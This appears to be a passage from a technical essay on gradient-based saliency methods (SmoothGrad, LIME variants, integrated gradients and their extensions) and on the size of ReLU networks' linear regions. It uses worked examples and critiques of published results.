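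Agarwal and colleagues state the equivalence for any function, which is slightly too broad. It relies on integration by parts, which fails if the output jumps, as a label does. For a function of one feature that steps from 0 to 1, the derivative is zero on both sides of the step, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME, centred on the step, returns a slope of 0.40/σ because the sampled outputs are higher on one side. C-LIME can therefore explain a label or a random forest, which SmoothGrad cannot.

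The methods also need very different numbers of copies. A least-squares fit with d features needs at least d + 1 outputs to determine its coefficients, or more than 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. SmoothGrad can use just 50 because each gradient supplies a derivative for every pixel. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues prove, the number of copies sufficient for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of d, while the number for C-LIME grows slightly faster than d. In their experiments, on small networks with at most 15 input features, 100 copies were enough to bring the two maps close together. C-LIME has the advantage of needing only the network's outputs, so people without access to the network's gradients can use it.

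The equivalence does not extend to the usual version of LIME for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into quartiles and records only whether an altered copy falls in the same quartile as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg applied this version to the linear function 10x₁ − 10x₂. The function's partial derivatives are equal in size, but in their example LIME's average coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. Each coefficient is proportional to the feature's partial derivative, but the constant of proportionality differs between features because it depends on the feature's position within its quartile as well as on the kernel width. When they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, only the second coefficient vanished. The surrogate's output at x was also generally wrong, even though the function was linear. SmoothGrad and C-LIME both return (10, −10) for this function at every noise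 level.

### How far the noise reaches

When x is an image, its noisy copies lie far from it, because small changes to many pixels add up to a long distance. Smilkov and colleagues describe the copies as samples from a neighbourhood of x, which suggests a small ball, but that picture is fair in two dimensions and not for images.

The squared length of the noise is the sum of d squares, each averaging σ², so the length is close to σ√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.15, the noise has a length of about 58, and its standard deviation across copies is about 0.11. Practically every copy therefore lies between 57.7 and 58.7 from the original image x, in a thin shell centred on x.

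Smilkov and colleagues mention adversarial examples, which networks misclassify although people can't distinguish them from the originals. Noise of length 58 is easy to see, as it changes the pixel values by 0.15 on average (root mean square), so the nearest misclassified image is presumably well inside the shell. The faint noise in their pixel experiment, with σ = 0.01, would have a length of about 3.9 at this image size. The partial derivatives had already changed a great deal within that distance, and the shell is about fifteen times as far away.

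The length of the noise can also overstate its effect on the label. Along any one fixed direction, the noise typically moves the image by only σ, because its length is spread over 150,528 perpendicular directions. If the decision boundary were flat and 1 away from x, noise with σ = 0.15 would push fewer than one copy in ten billion across it, even though every copy lies about 58 from x. Real boundaries curve, so this figure is only an illustration, but it helps explain how a network can keep its label on almost every noisy copy when misclassified images lie much closer to x than any of those copies.

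Replacing the Gaussian with an evenly filled ball would not help. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies within 1% of its surface, so random points from a ball of radius 58 would also land on a shell. The problem is the noise level. Getting copies at a distance of about 1 would require setting σ to 0.0026, far below the recommended 0.1 to 0.2.

When a table has few features, the noisy copies don't lie in a distant shell around the input, but the noise can still be too large to count as local. In their main experiments, Agarwal and colleagues rescaled each feature in their two real datasets to a standard deviation of 1 and then added noise with σ = 1. A company's noisy copies therefore varied about as much in each feature as the companies in the dataset did. A linear model fitted to such copies describes the network's average behaviour over much of the data, with some emphasis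 on that company.

### Whether averaging smooths the gradient

Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad gives similar maps for similar inputs if the network's gradient is never longer than some M. They conclude that the exact SmoothGrad maps of two inputs then differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. Noise around two nearby inputs covers almost the same points, so the two average gradients are nearly equal. The bound does not depend on the number of features.

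The constant in this bound is too small. For the function |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1, SmoothGrad's output at zero changes at a rate of 0.80/σ, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5/σ. The error arises because the proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions where it needs twice that distance. Correcting this gives a weaker bound of M/σ.

Even the corrected guarantee covers only very short distances. It allows a map to reverse from a gradient of length M to its opposite between inputs 2σ apart. For images with σ = 0.15, that is 0.3, while the noisy copies lie 58 from the original input. The guarantee also applies only to the expected map, so two maps that each average 50 fresh copies will differ by some additional random error. In experiments, the maps were more stable than the theory guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues compared each test input's map with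 those of ten neighbours, made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input. The largest difference approached zero as the number of noisy copies grew. SmoothGrad reached this stability with fewer copies than C-LIME.

However, stability is not evidence of accuracy. As σ grows, the bound tightens, and in the two-ReLU example the map approaches (−0.5, 0.5) at every input. This limiting map is perfectly stable, but at (1, 1) it gives the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in x₁.

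Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the guarantee. They expanded SmoothGrad as a series that begins

∇f(x) + (σ²/2)·Δ∇f(x) + …,

where Δ adds up the second derivatives with respect to each feature, and the later terms contain higher derivatives and higher powers of σ. The plain gradient appears unchanged as the first term, and no term represents a smoothed gradient. They concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth.

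Their series is correct for smooth functions, but their conclusion does not follow, because the later terms do the smoothing. The wiggly function from the previous section, x + 0.001·sin(3000x), shows this. Its slope swings between −2 and 4. With σ = 0.001, the series at zero is 4 − 13.5 + 30.4 − 45.6 and so on, and it adds up to 1.03. The first term still contains the wiggle, and the other terms cancel nearly all of it. The series is therefore consistent with the guarantee, though stopping after two or three terms would give a badly wrong answer.

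The series is less useful for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. In the two-ReLU example, every term after the first vanishes, so the series gives (1, 1) at all noise levels. The true average at σ = 0.5 is (0.60, 0.92), and the whole difference comes from the kinks. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are not smooth but argue that smooth functions can approximate them. However, a smooth function that closely follows a kink has very large higher derivatives near it, so a short series fails there for the same reason it fails for the wiggle.

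Seo and colleagues also studied VarGrad, which maps the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. They found that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient at x. Adding a linear function to the score shifts every gradient by the same amount, so the variance stays the same. This suggests that VarGrad is better used to show where SmoothGrad's surrogate fits badly, since the variances summed over all features equal the smallest gradient-matching loss that any linear model can achieve. In the example at σ = 0.5, the variances are 0.56 for x₁ and 0.07 for x₂, correctly marking the coefficient of x₁ as less reliable. VarGrad needs no gradients beyond those used for SmoothGrad, and publishing it beside a SmoothGrad map would give readers some idea of the map's error.

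### The trade-off between a clean map and the original network

If SmoothGrad explains f_σ and not f, it matters how far apart the two are in real networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat a function as a sum of waves. Taking a gradient amplifies the high-frequency waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise suppresses them, because it multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). This factor nearly removed the wiggle above.

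Their first measure, expected frequency, describes how grainy a map is. They replace the map's values with rankings, split the resulting picture into waves across its width and height, and compute

EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the picture's power at frequency ω. A map with a few broad patches has a low EF, and a speckled map has a high one.

The second measure, the explanation gap, is the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and the smoothed surrogate, summed over the data. Many methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap with a proxy, the absolute difference between the EF of the plain gradient and the EF of the method's map. They average over 1,000 images.

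They also tried to make plain gradients less grainy by changing the network itself. In place of each ReLU they used a softened version,

ln(1 + exp(βx)) / β,

which approximates a ReLU convolved with a Gaussian. A large β gives almost an ordinary ReLU. At β = 0.9 the kink becomes a gentle bend, and the unit outputs 0.77 at zero, where a ReLU outputs 0. SmoothGrad smooths a finished network for the purpose of explaining it, whereas these networks are smooth from the start of training. On three image datasets, one of them at two image sizes, and with ten random initialisations each, EF rose on average as β increased.

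The results below compare plain gradients with SmoothGrad on Mehrpanah and colleagues' scale. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and data | EF, plain gradient | EF, SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
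| Convolutional, softened ReLU (β = 0.9), Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| ViT-B16 with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.000 |

In the ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered EF by more than a quarter and had the largest estimated gap of the methods tested. Softening the ReLUs lowered the plain gradient's EF by almost half, and SmoothGrad then reduced it little further. In the two ImageNet networks, SmoothGrad lowered EF much less, by about 6% in ResNet50 and less than 1% in the transformer. Transformers may therefore need much less smoothing than the convolutional networks for which Smilkov and colleagues designed the method. Activation smoothness also doesn't fully explain the results. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the transformer with GELU, a smooth alternative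 to ReLU, EF was slightly higher than with ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the opposite of what their theory predicts.

Softening a network lowers the accuracy it reaches. To compare networks at a similar stage of training, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at 60% validation accuracy. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy, and the link between β and graininess became less clear. A softened network's clean gradient also explains only that network's decisions, so a lender that has already refused applicants with a ReLU network cannot use it to explain those refusals.

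The estimated gap is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because it compares how grainy two maps are and ignores where their bright pixels are. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that shifting a map sideways doesn't change the gap, but a method could therefore move every highlight off the object and still have a gap of zero. Reversing the sign of every entry wouldn't change the gap either. So a large estimated gap is good evidence that a method has changed the map, but a small one is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

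The definition of the gap also assumes an infinitesimally small neighbourhood, because it treats the plain gradient as correct and so gives it a gap of zero. For someone interested in larger changes to the input, SmoothGrad's difference from the plain gradient can be an improvement, as in the two-ReLU example.

Smilkov and colleagues reported that adding noise to the training images made maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, found that training with Gaussian noise had a negligible effect on the fast waves in the gradient. The first group compared maps by eye, while the second measured the gradient's spectrum. They also used different networks, so the effect may depend on the architecture or the amount of noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues found a much larger effect from batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals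 inside a network during training, which made the gradients considerably grainier.

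## Integrated gradients: a path from a baseline instead of a ball

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the input itself, whereas SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input. For a photograph, the baseline is often a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method to deal with saturation, which occurs when a feature has already raised an output as far as it can, so small changes to the feature have no effect.

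Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero and the saliency map is blank, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. This violates one of their axioms, sensitivity, which requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution (their word for a number in the map). A surrogate fitted near the input, as in LIME, can fail in the same way, because the fitted region may not reach beyond the flat part.

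The blank map is still correct as a local linear model, because the plain gradient's surrogate at x = 2 is the constant 1, which equals the network's output wherever x is at least 1. Sundararajan and colleagues instead want to know how much of the output comes from x being 2 rather than 0.

### The formula and its built-in check

Let u be the baseline. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(u + α(x − u)) dα.

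As α goes from 0 to 1, the point u + α(x − u) moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average partial derivative for feature i along this path, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes. In the saturation example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the feature's change of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

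The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1.5), shows how the method divides a change between features. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the path to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α). The first ReLU switches on halfway and the second stays off, so the average gradient and the attributions are both (0.5, 0.5). The path to (2, 1) runs through (2α, α), and the first ReLU is on for the last two thirds of it and the second for the last quarter. The average derivative is 2/3 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/6 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. Multiplying by the distances, 2 and 1, gives attributions of (1/3, 2/3).

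Both pairs add up to 1, which is the network's score of 1 at each input minus its score of 0 at the baseline. The attributions add up to this difference for every ReLU network and every baseline, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − uᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ. The integral of this rate is f(x) − f(u), and the integral of its ith term is the attribution of xᵢ, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(u).

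Completeness lets a reader treat the attributions as shares of the score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score, while unbonded pairs contributed −3%.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to about f(x) − f(u), and to use more steps if they don't. The check takes little computation, but it tests only the total. With two steps on the path to (2, 1), the gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 1) and give attributions of (0, 1). Their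 sum equals f(x) − f(u) exactly, even though the first attribution should be 1/3.

### A linear fit along a segment

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret a gradient explanation as a linear model on a small ball, which fits integrated gradients badly. Integrated gradients uses gradients from a segment that has x at one end, and the segment can be very long. A 224 by 224 colour photograph whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 lies about 194 from a black image, more than three times as far as it lies from SmoothGrad's noisy copies at σ = 0.15. A segment also has no volume, so practically no real data lie on it, and nobody can use real examples to estimate the linear model's error there.

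Han and colleagues nevertheless recover the method as a linear fit, by minimising the gradient-matching loss over the segment from a baseline of zero. The inputs of their surrogate are fractions of the features. Let ξᵢ be the fraction of the way that feature i has moved from its baseline value to its value in x. The network's derivative with respect to ξᵢ is (xᵢ − uᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ, and the constant that best matches it along the segment is its average, IGᵢ. With f(u) as the intercept, the surrogate is

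g(ξ) = f(u) + Σᵢ IGᵢ·ξᵢ.

Completeness means this surrogate equals the network at both ends of the segment, but the two can differ widely in between. On the path to (2, 1), the surrogate rises steadily from 0 to 1. The network stays at 0 for the first third, climbs to 1.25 at the three-quarter mark, where the surrogate gives 0.75, and then falls back to 1.

Because it uses fractions, the method also doesn't return a linear network's weights. If f(x) = w·x + b, the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ). With a zero baseline this is weight times input, so a feature whose value is zero gets no attribution, however large its weight. Han and colleagues think an explanation of a linear network should recover that network, so they suggest writing the surrogate in the original features. This removes the factor xᵢ − uᵢ and leaves the average gradient, which is (1/6, 2/3) at (2, 1). The change is mostly one of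 units, since both versions describe the same linear function wherever the features differ from the baseline. But the units matter to a reader, because the average gradient, unlike the original attributions, can be compared with a plain gradient but doesn't add up to the change in the output.

In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, changed the features that each method ranked as least important, and measured how far the prediction moved. The less it moved, the better the method. Integrated gradients was among the best methods when they replaced the features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise instead. Replacing a feature with zero moves it to the baseline, so each method did well on the kind of change it describes.

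### What the outputs on the segment leave open

The network's outputs along the segment determine the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided among the features. At each point, these outputs determine only the derivative in the segment's direction. Dividing the sum requires the partial derivative for each feature, which measures how the output changes when that feature alone changes, and such a change usually moves the input off the segment.

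Suppose we add 10(x₁ − x₂) to the example's score. The two features are equal everywhere on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the added term is zero there and the outputs on the path don't change. The attributions, however, change from (0.5, 0.5) to (10.5, −9.5).

Something similar happens in the lender's network, whose approve logit is 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) for income x₁ and debt x₂. The logit is 2 at every point on the path from (0, 0) to the applicant at (2, 1). The attributions are 4 for income and −4 for debt, which sum to zero, matching the change in the logit. A network that gave every applicant a logit of 2 would have the same outputs on this path, but its attributions would be zero. The map also makes income and debt look equally important, but only because this applicant has twice as much income as debt. The plain gradient, (2, −4), gives debt twice the weight of income.

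The neighbourhood is better described as a tube around the segment than as the segment itself, with the tube narrow enough that only the gradients on the segment count. Han and colleagues' derivation works only if the fractions ξᵢ are all equal when one draws the points, so that the points fall on the segment, but vary separately when one takes the derivatives. If the fractions were drawn independently, the points would fill a rectangle, and the attributions at (2, 1) would be (0.5, 0.75), which add up to 1.25 and break completeness.

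Integrated gradients uses a straight line, but any path that moves the features from baseline to input gives complete attributions. At (2, 1), moving x₁ first and then x₂ gives attributions of (0, 1), and moving x₂ first gives (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. Averaging over several paths can also do this. The Shapley-Shubik method, which economists developed for sharing costs, averages over every order in which the features could change, and gives (0.5, 0.5) in this example.

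The two methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. Shapley-Shubik gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Both answers satisfy completeness, so it can't decide between them, and theorists have since proved an impossibility result about what a reader can learn from complete attributions.

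### Opposite signs for the same feature

At (2, 1) the plain gradient is (−1, 1) and the attributions are (1/3, 2/3), so the two maps give x₁ opposite signs. They differ because the plain gradient reflects only the last part of the path, where the second ReLU is on. As x₁ increases from 0 to 1.5, its attribution grows to 0.83. From 1.5 to 2, the second ReLU is on and increasing x₁ lowers the score, which reduces the attribution by 0.5 to 1/3.

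Both maps are correct. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, exactly as the gradient predicts. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 0 also lowers the score, from 1 to 0, which is consistent with a positive attribution.

The plain gradient suits an applicant who wants to know which small change would help, and integrated gradients suits someone who wants to know why the score differs from that of a blank application. Using either map for the other's purpose would be a mistake. The surrogate behind integrated gradients predicts that raising x₁ by 0.1 will raise the score by about 0.02. The gradient's surrogate predicts a score of 3 when x₁ is 0, where the network gives 0.

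### What can be saved of the local reading

If the whole segment lies in one linear region, the gradient is constant along it, so the average gradient equals the plain gradient. Dividing each attribution by xᵢ − uᵢ then recovers the weights of the local surrogate, as it does for the lender's applicant. The same is true for the logits of any ReLU network without constant terms if the baseline is zero, because scaling an input to such a network by a positive number never switches a ReLU on or off. Most networks have constant terms, so in general one has to check whether the segment stays in one region.

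One can also shorten the segment. Han and colleagues let the fractions run from some value a up to 1 instead of from 0, and then let a approach 1. The fit tends to xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, the explanation known as gradient times input. (Moving the baseline itself towards x would shrink every attribution to zero. This limit avoids that by keeping the full xᵢ as the multiplier.)

Gradient times input is local because it uses only the gradient at x, and where a feature isn't zero, dividing by it recovers that feature's gradient. But the method isn't complete, since at (2, 1) it gives (−2, 1), which adds up to −1, while the score is 1.

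Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, tried to keep the multiplication by a difference while replacing the path with a cloud of points around x. Their method, SmoothTaylor, draws noisy copies z = x + ε, writes a first-order Taylor expansion from each copy back to x, and averages the terms for each feature:

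STᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − zᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ(z).

Each copy is its own baseline, so the difference xᵢ − zᵢ is inside the average instead of in front of it. With Gaussian noise, this is SmoothGrad with one extra step, which multiplies each copy's gradient by the noise in that copy before averaging. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Goh and colleagues found that SmoothTaylor, with a noise level tuned to each image, gave less grainy maps than integrated gradients and better identified regions whose replacement lowered the network's score.

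Multiplying by xᵢ − zᵢ changes the meaning of the average more than Goh and colleagues suggest. This difference equals −εᵢ, which is positive as often as negative, so for a linear network the terms cancel and the expected map is zero. For other networks, Stein's identity shows that the expected value for each feature is −σ² times the smoothed network's second derivative with respect to that feature, so SmoothTaylor measures curvature. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, SmoothTaylor gives (0.19, −0.05), while SmoothGrad gives (0.60, 0.92). SmoothTaylor's value for x₂ is negative even though raising x₂ never lowers this network's score.

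Goh and colleagues used 100 to 200 copies and displayed absolute values. With so few copies, the cancellation is incomplete, and the remainder at each pixel tends to be larger where the gradient is larger. This may partly explain why their maps still highlight sensible regions. But these remainders are not the coefficients of a local linear model, so SmoothTaylor links the two methods only in form.

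### Choosing a baseline is choosing a region

For a given input, the baseline determines the segment, and therefore which part of the input space the attributions describe. The table shows how the attributions at (2, 1) change with the baseline.

| Baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
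| (1.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the baseline at (1.5, 1), the segment stays inside the linear region that contains (2, 1), and the attribution for x₁ has the same sign as the plain gradient. With the baseline at (1, 1), the score's rise and fall cancel, so x₁ gets an attribution of zero even though the score depends on it along the whole segment.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole score rather than only the difference between two scores. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal of its own. A photograph of a microscope, altered slightly so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero, would meet the first condition, but the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. A black image or an image of random noise meets both conditions.

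Goh and colleagues object that black and noise images are unlike the network's training data, so the path runs through inputs where the network's behaviour may be irrelevant. A black baseline also hides dark objects, because a black pixel does not change along the path and so gets an attribution of zero. Goh and colleagues suspect that no single baseline is both consistent across inputs and close to the data.

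The choice of baseline affected how well the maps scored in their tests. They replaced the most highlighted patches of each photograph with noise, one after another, and measured the area under the curve of the network's falling score. A smaller area means a better map. Switching from a black baseline to a random one reduced the area from 23.6 to 21.5 for one classifier and from 22.9 to 21.1 for another.

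Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tried twelve baselines with their own variant of the method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Black, white and other single-colour baselines gave similar results, but Gaussian noise cut the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object from 0.132 to 0.032 in the vision transformer EVA-02, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In ResNet101, a convolutional network, the overlap hardly changed, from 0.162 to 0.158. A baseline that is harmless for one network can therefore be a poor choice for another. The choice of baseline may matter more for ordinary integrated gradients, because the variant doesn't multiply by xᵢ − uᵢ and depends on the baseline only through the path.

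### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana and colleagues designed their variant to make maps more stable under small changes to the input. It follows the same straight path, but at each step it takes the change in the network's output, δf, and divides it among the features using weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i at that step. These are the most even weights possible (those with the highest entropy) that still keep the weighted average of the squared derivatives above a chosen level. The temperature τ controls how even they are. A small τ gives nearly all of δf to the features with the largest derivatives, and a large τ spreads it almost equally. Myana and colleagues use τ = 3 in most experiments.

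The attributions are still complete, because the weights at each step add up to 1. In other ways the method is further from a linear model than integrated gradients is. Squaring removes the sign of each derivative. On the last quarter of the path to (2, 1), the score falls by 0.25 because of x₁ while x₂ pushes it up, yet the method assigns half of the fall to each feature. The final attributions are (0.5, 0.5) at every temperature. The method also gives credit to features that don't affect the output, since exp(0) is 1. In this example, a third input with no effect would receive 26% of the credit at τ = 3, which violates another of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms.

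To measure stability, Myana and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs, made 50 random changes to each, with no pixel value moving by more than 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the map. The raw measure is the distance between the maps before and after the change. The relative measure divides the proportional change in the map by the proportional change in the image. On both measures, lower values mean the map is more stable.

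| Network | Raw, integrated gradients | Raw, entropy-regularised | Relative, integrated gradients | Relative, entropy-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.00009 | 30.3 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.00007 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.00010 | 23.1 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.00030 | 20.6 | 4.9 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.00007 | 134.2 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.00004 | 42.1 | 0.8 |

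The paper claims an improvement of up to four orders of magnitude over integrated gradients, but this is based on raw measures. Maps with small values score better on those measures, and the paper's method produces very small values because it spreads one output change almost evenly over 150,000 of them. On the relative measure, the improvement is still large, between 4 and 84 times. This range probably also overstates the improvement, because an even background adds to the size of the map without changing much itself. For a vision transformer trained on photographs of pets, the method did worse than integrated gradients on the relative measure, scoring 26.0 against 10.2.

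The variant was stable and still ranked pixels usefully. In tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their attribution, it did about as well as the strongest competing method. At each step the weights preserve the order of the squared derivatives, so a nearly even map can still rank pixels well. But the ranking is not enough for someone who wants the coefficients of a linear model.

Myana and colleagues support the results with a theorem that splits the change in the map into two parts. One part comes from the change in the network's outputs along the path, and its bound doesn't depend on τ. The other comes from the change in the weights, and its bound is

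L_f² · L_g · ‖x − u‖ · ‖η‖ / (2τ),

where η is the change to the input, L_f is a limit on the length of the gradient, and L_g is a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Raising τ shrinks this part, while a longer path weakens the guarantee. Nobody can compute L_f and L_g exactly for a typical deep network, so the theorem explains why a higher temperature helps but can't tell a user which temperature to choose.

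The theorem requires L_g to be finite. According to Myana and colleagues, this holds for networks with smooth activations, which in their tests were ViT-Base, DeiT3, EVA-02 and EfficientNet. It fails for ReLU networks such as ResNet101, whose gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches. For these they prove the result for the network averaged over Gaussian noise, the same f_σ that SmoothGrad explains. They note that reducing σ can bring f_σ arbitrarily close to the original network. But the limit on L_g for f_σ grows in proportion to 1/σ, so the theorem's bound becomes useless as f_σ approaches the original network. The measured gains on ResNet101 are as large as on the smooth networks, but the theorem does not guarantee them for ReLU networks.

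## Finding the radius within which the linear model holds

In the two-ReLU example, the surrogate at (1, 1) matches the network exactly out to a distance of 0.5. At (2, 1), a distance of 1 away, the surrogate predicts 2 and the network gives 1. The radius is easy to read off the formula with only two hidden units, but larger ReLU networks require a calculation. Networks with smooth activations have no exact radius, so someone has to choose an error tolerance and measure how far from the input the surrogate stays within it.

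### The distance to the nearest switch

As long as no hidden unit in a ReLU network switches on or off, the network is a series of weighted sums, so it computes a single linear function. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes these regions as convex polytopes, shapes with flat sides and no dents. The network's value and gradient at one input determine its function throughout that input's region, so the linear model built from the plain gradient is exact at least as far as the region's nearest side.

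To find that side, let z_j be the pre-activation of hidden unit j, the number that enters its ReLU. The unit switches where z_j crosses zero. Within the region z_j is itself a linear function of the input, so it changes by at most ‖∇z_j‖ per unit of distance. Reaching zero therefore takes a distance of at least |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖, and moving straight along the gradient, or straight against it, takes exactly that. The distance from x to the nearest switch is the smallest of these values:

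r(x) = minⱼ |z_j(x)| / ‖∇z_j(x)‖.

At (1, 1), the first unit has a pre-activation of 1 and a gradient of (1, 1), so its distance is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The second has a pre-activation of −0.5 and a gradient of (1, 0), so its distance is 0.5. The radius is the smaller of the two, 0.5. For the lender's applicant at (2, 1), the only unit has a pre-activation of 1 and a gradient of (1, −2), so the radius is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The point (1.8, 1.45), where the lender's surrogate failed in the earlier example, is 0.49 away, just outside this radius.

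The pre-activation of a unit in a deeper layer is linear only while the earlier units keep their states, so its edge can bend where one of them switches. The minimum distance still gives the correct radius, because every pre-activation stays linear until the first switch anywhere in the network. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves the formula this way, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses the same formula. If the example network had a second-layer unit whose pre-activation is the first ReLU's output minus 1.3, that pre-activation would be −0.3 at (1, 1), and its gradient, computed through the first layer, would be (1, 1). The unit's edge would be 0.21 away, reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.21.

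The radius falls even if the new unit has no effect on the output, because the formula includes every switch, even those that leave the explained output's gradient unchanged. The surrogate may therefore stay exact beyond r(x). The formula applies only to logits and differences between logits, because softmax makes probabilities nonlinear within a region.

One forward pass gives every pre-activation, but computing the gradients in the usual way takes a backward pass for each hidden unit. Lee and colleagues avoid this by freezing the pattern of on and off units, which turns the network into a linear one. They feed it an input of all zeros and then, for each feature, an input with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the first result from each of the others gives the derivative of every unit with respect to the corresponding feature. This takes one more pass than there are features,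 or about 268,000 passes for the 299 by 299 pixel colour images in their largest experiment, where they considered the exact calculation impractical without a cluster of processors.

Checking a single direction takes much less computation. Because regions are convex, if x and another input have the same activation pattern, so does every point between them. A binary search along the line then finds the region's edge in a few dozen forward passes.

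### How large the regions are

Hanin and Rolnick proved that a network with random initial weights typically has far fewer linear regions than possible activation patterns, whose number doubles with every hidden unit. The average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units. They then trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed close to the number of hidden units throughout training.

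They also measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest edge of a linear region. In a network with N hidden units, this distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training. For three hidden layers of 64 units each, that range is 0.002 to 0.008.

Lee and colleagues found even smaller distances. In a fully connected network that classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly, the median radius was 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 test images was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one of its 256 grey levels moves the image by 0.0039. For a typical digit, then, the smallest change that an image file can record already leaves the ball in which the surrogate is certain to be exact. No two of the test images were in the same region. In a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of vowels, the median radius was 0.00006, though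 the scale of those inputs is different. (Training that rewards larger regions can increase the radius many times over.)

In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) similarly found that, after normal training, the linear regions of networks with one hidden layer were too small to give any meaningful guarantee about the label.

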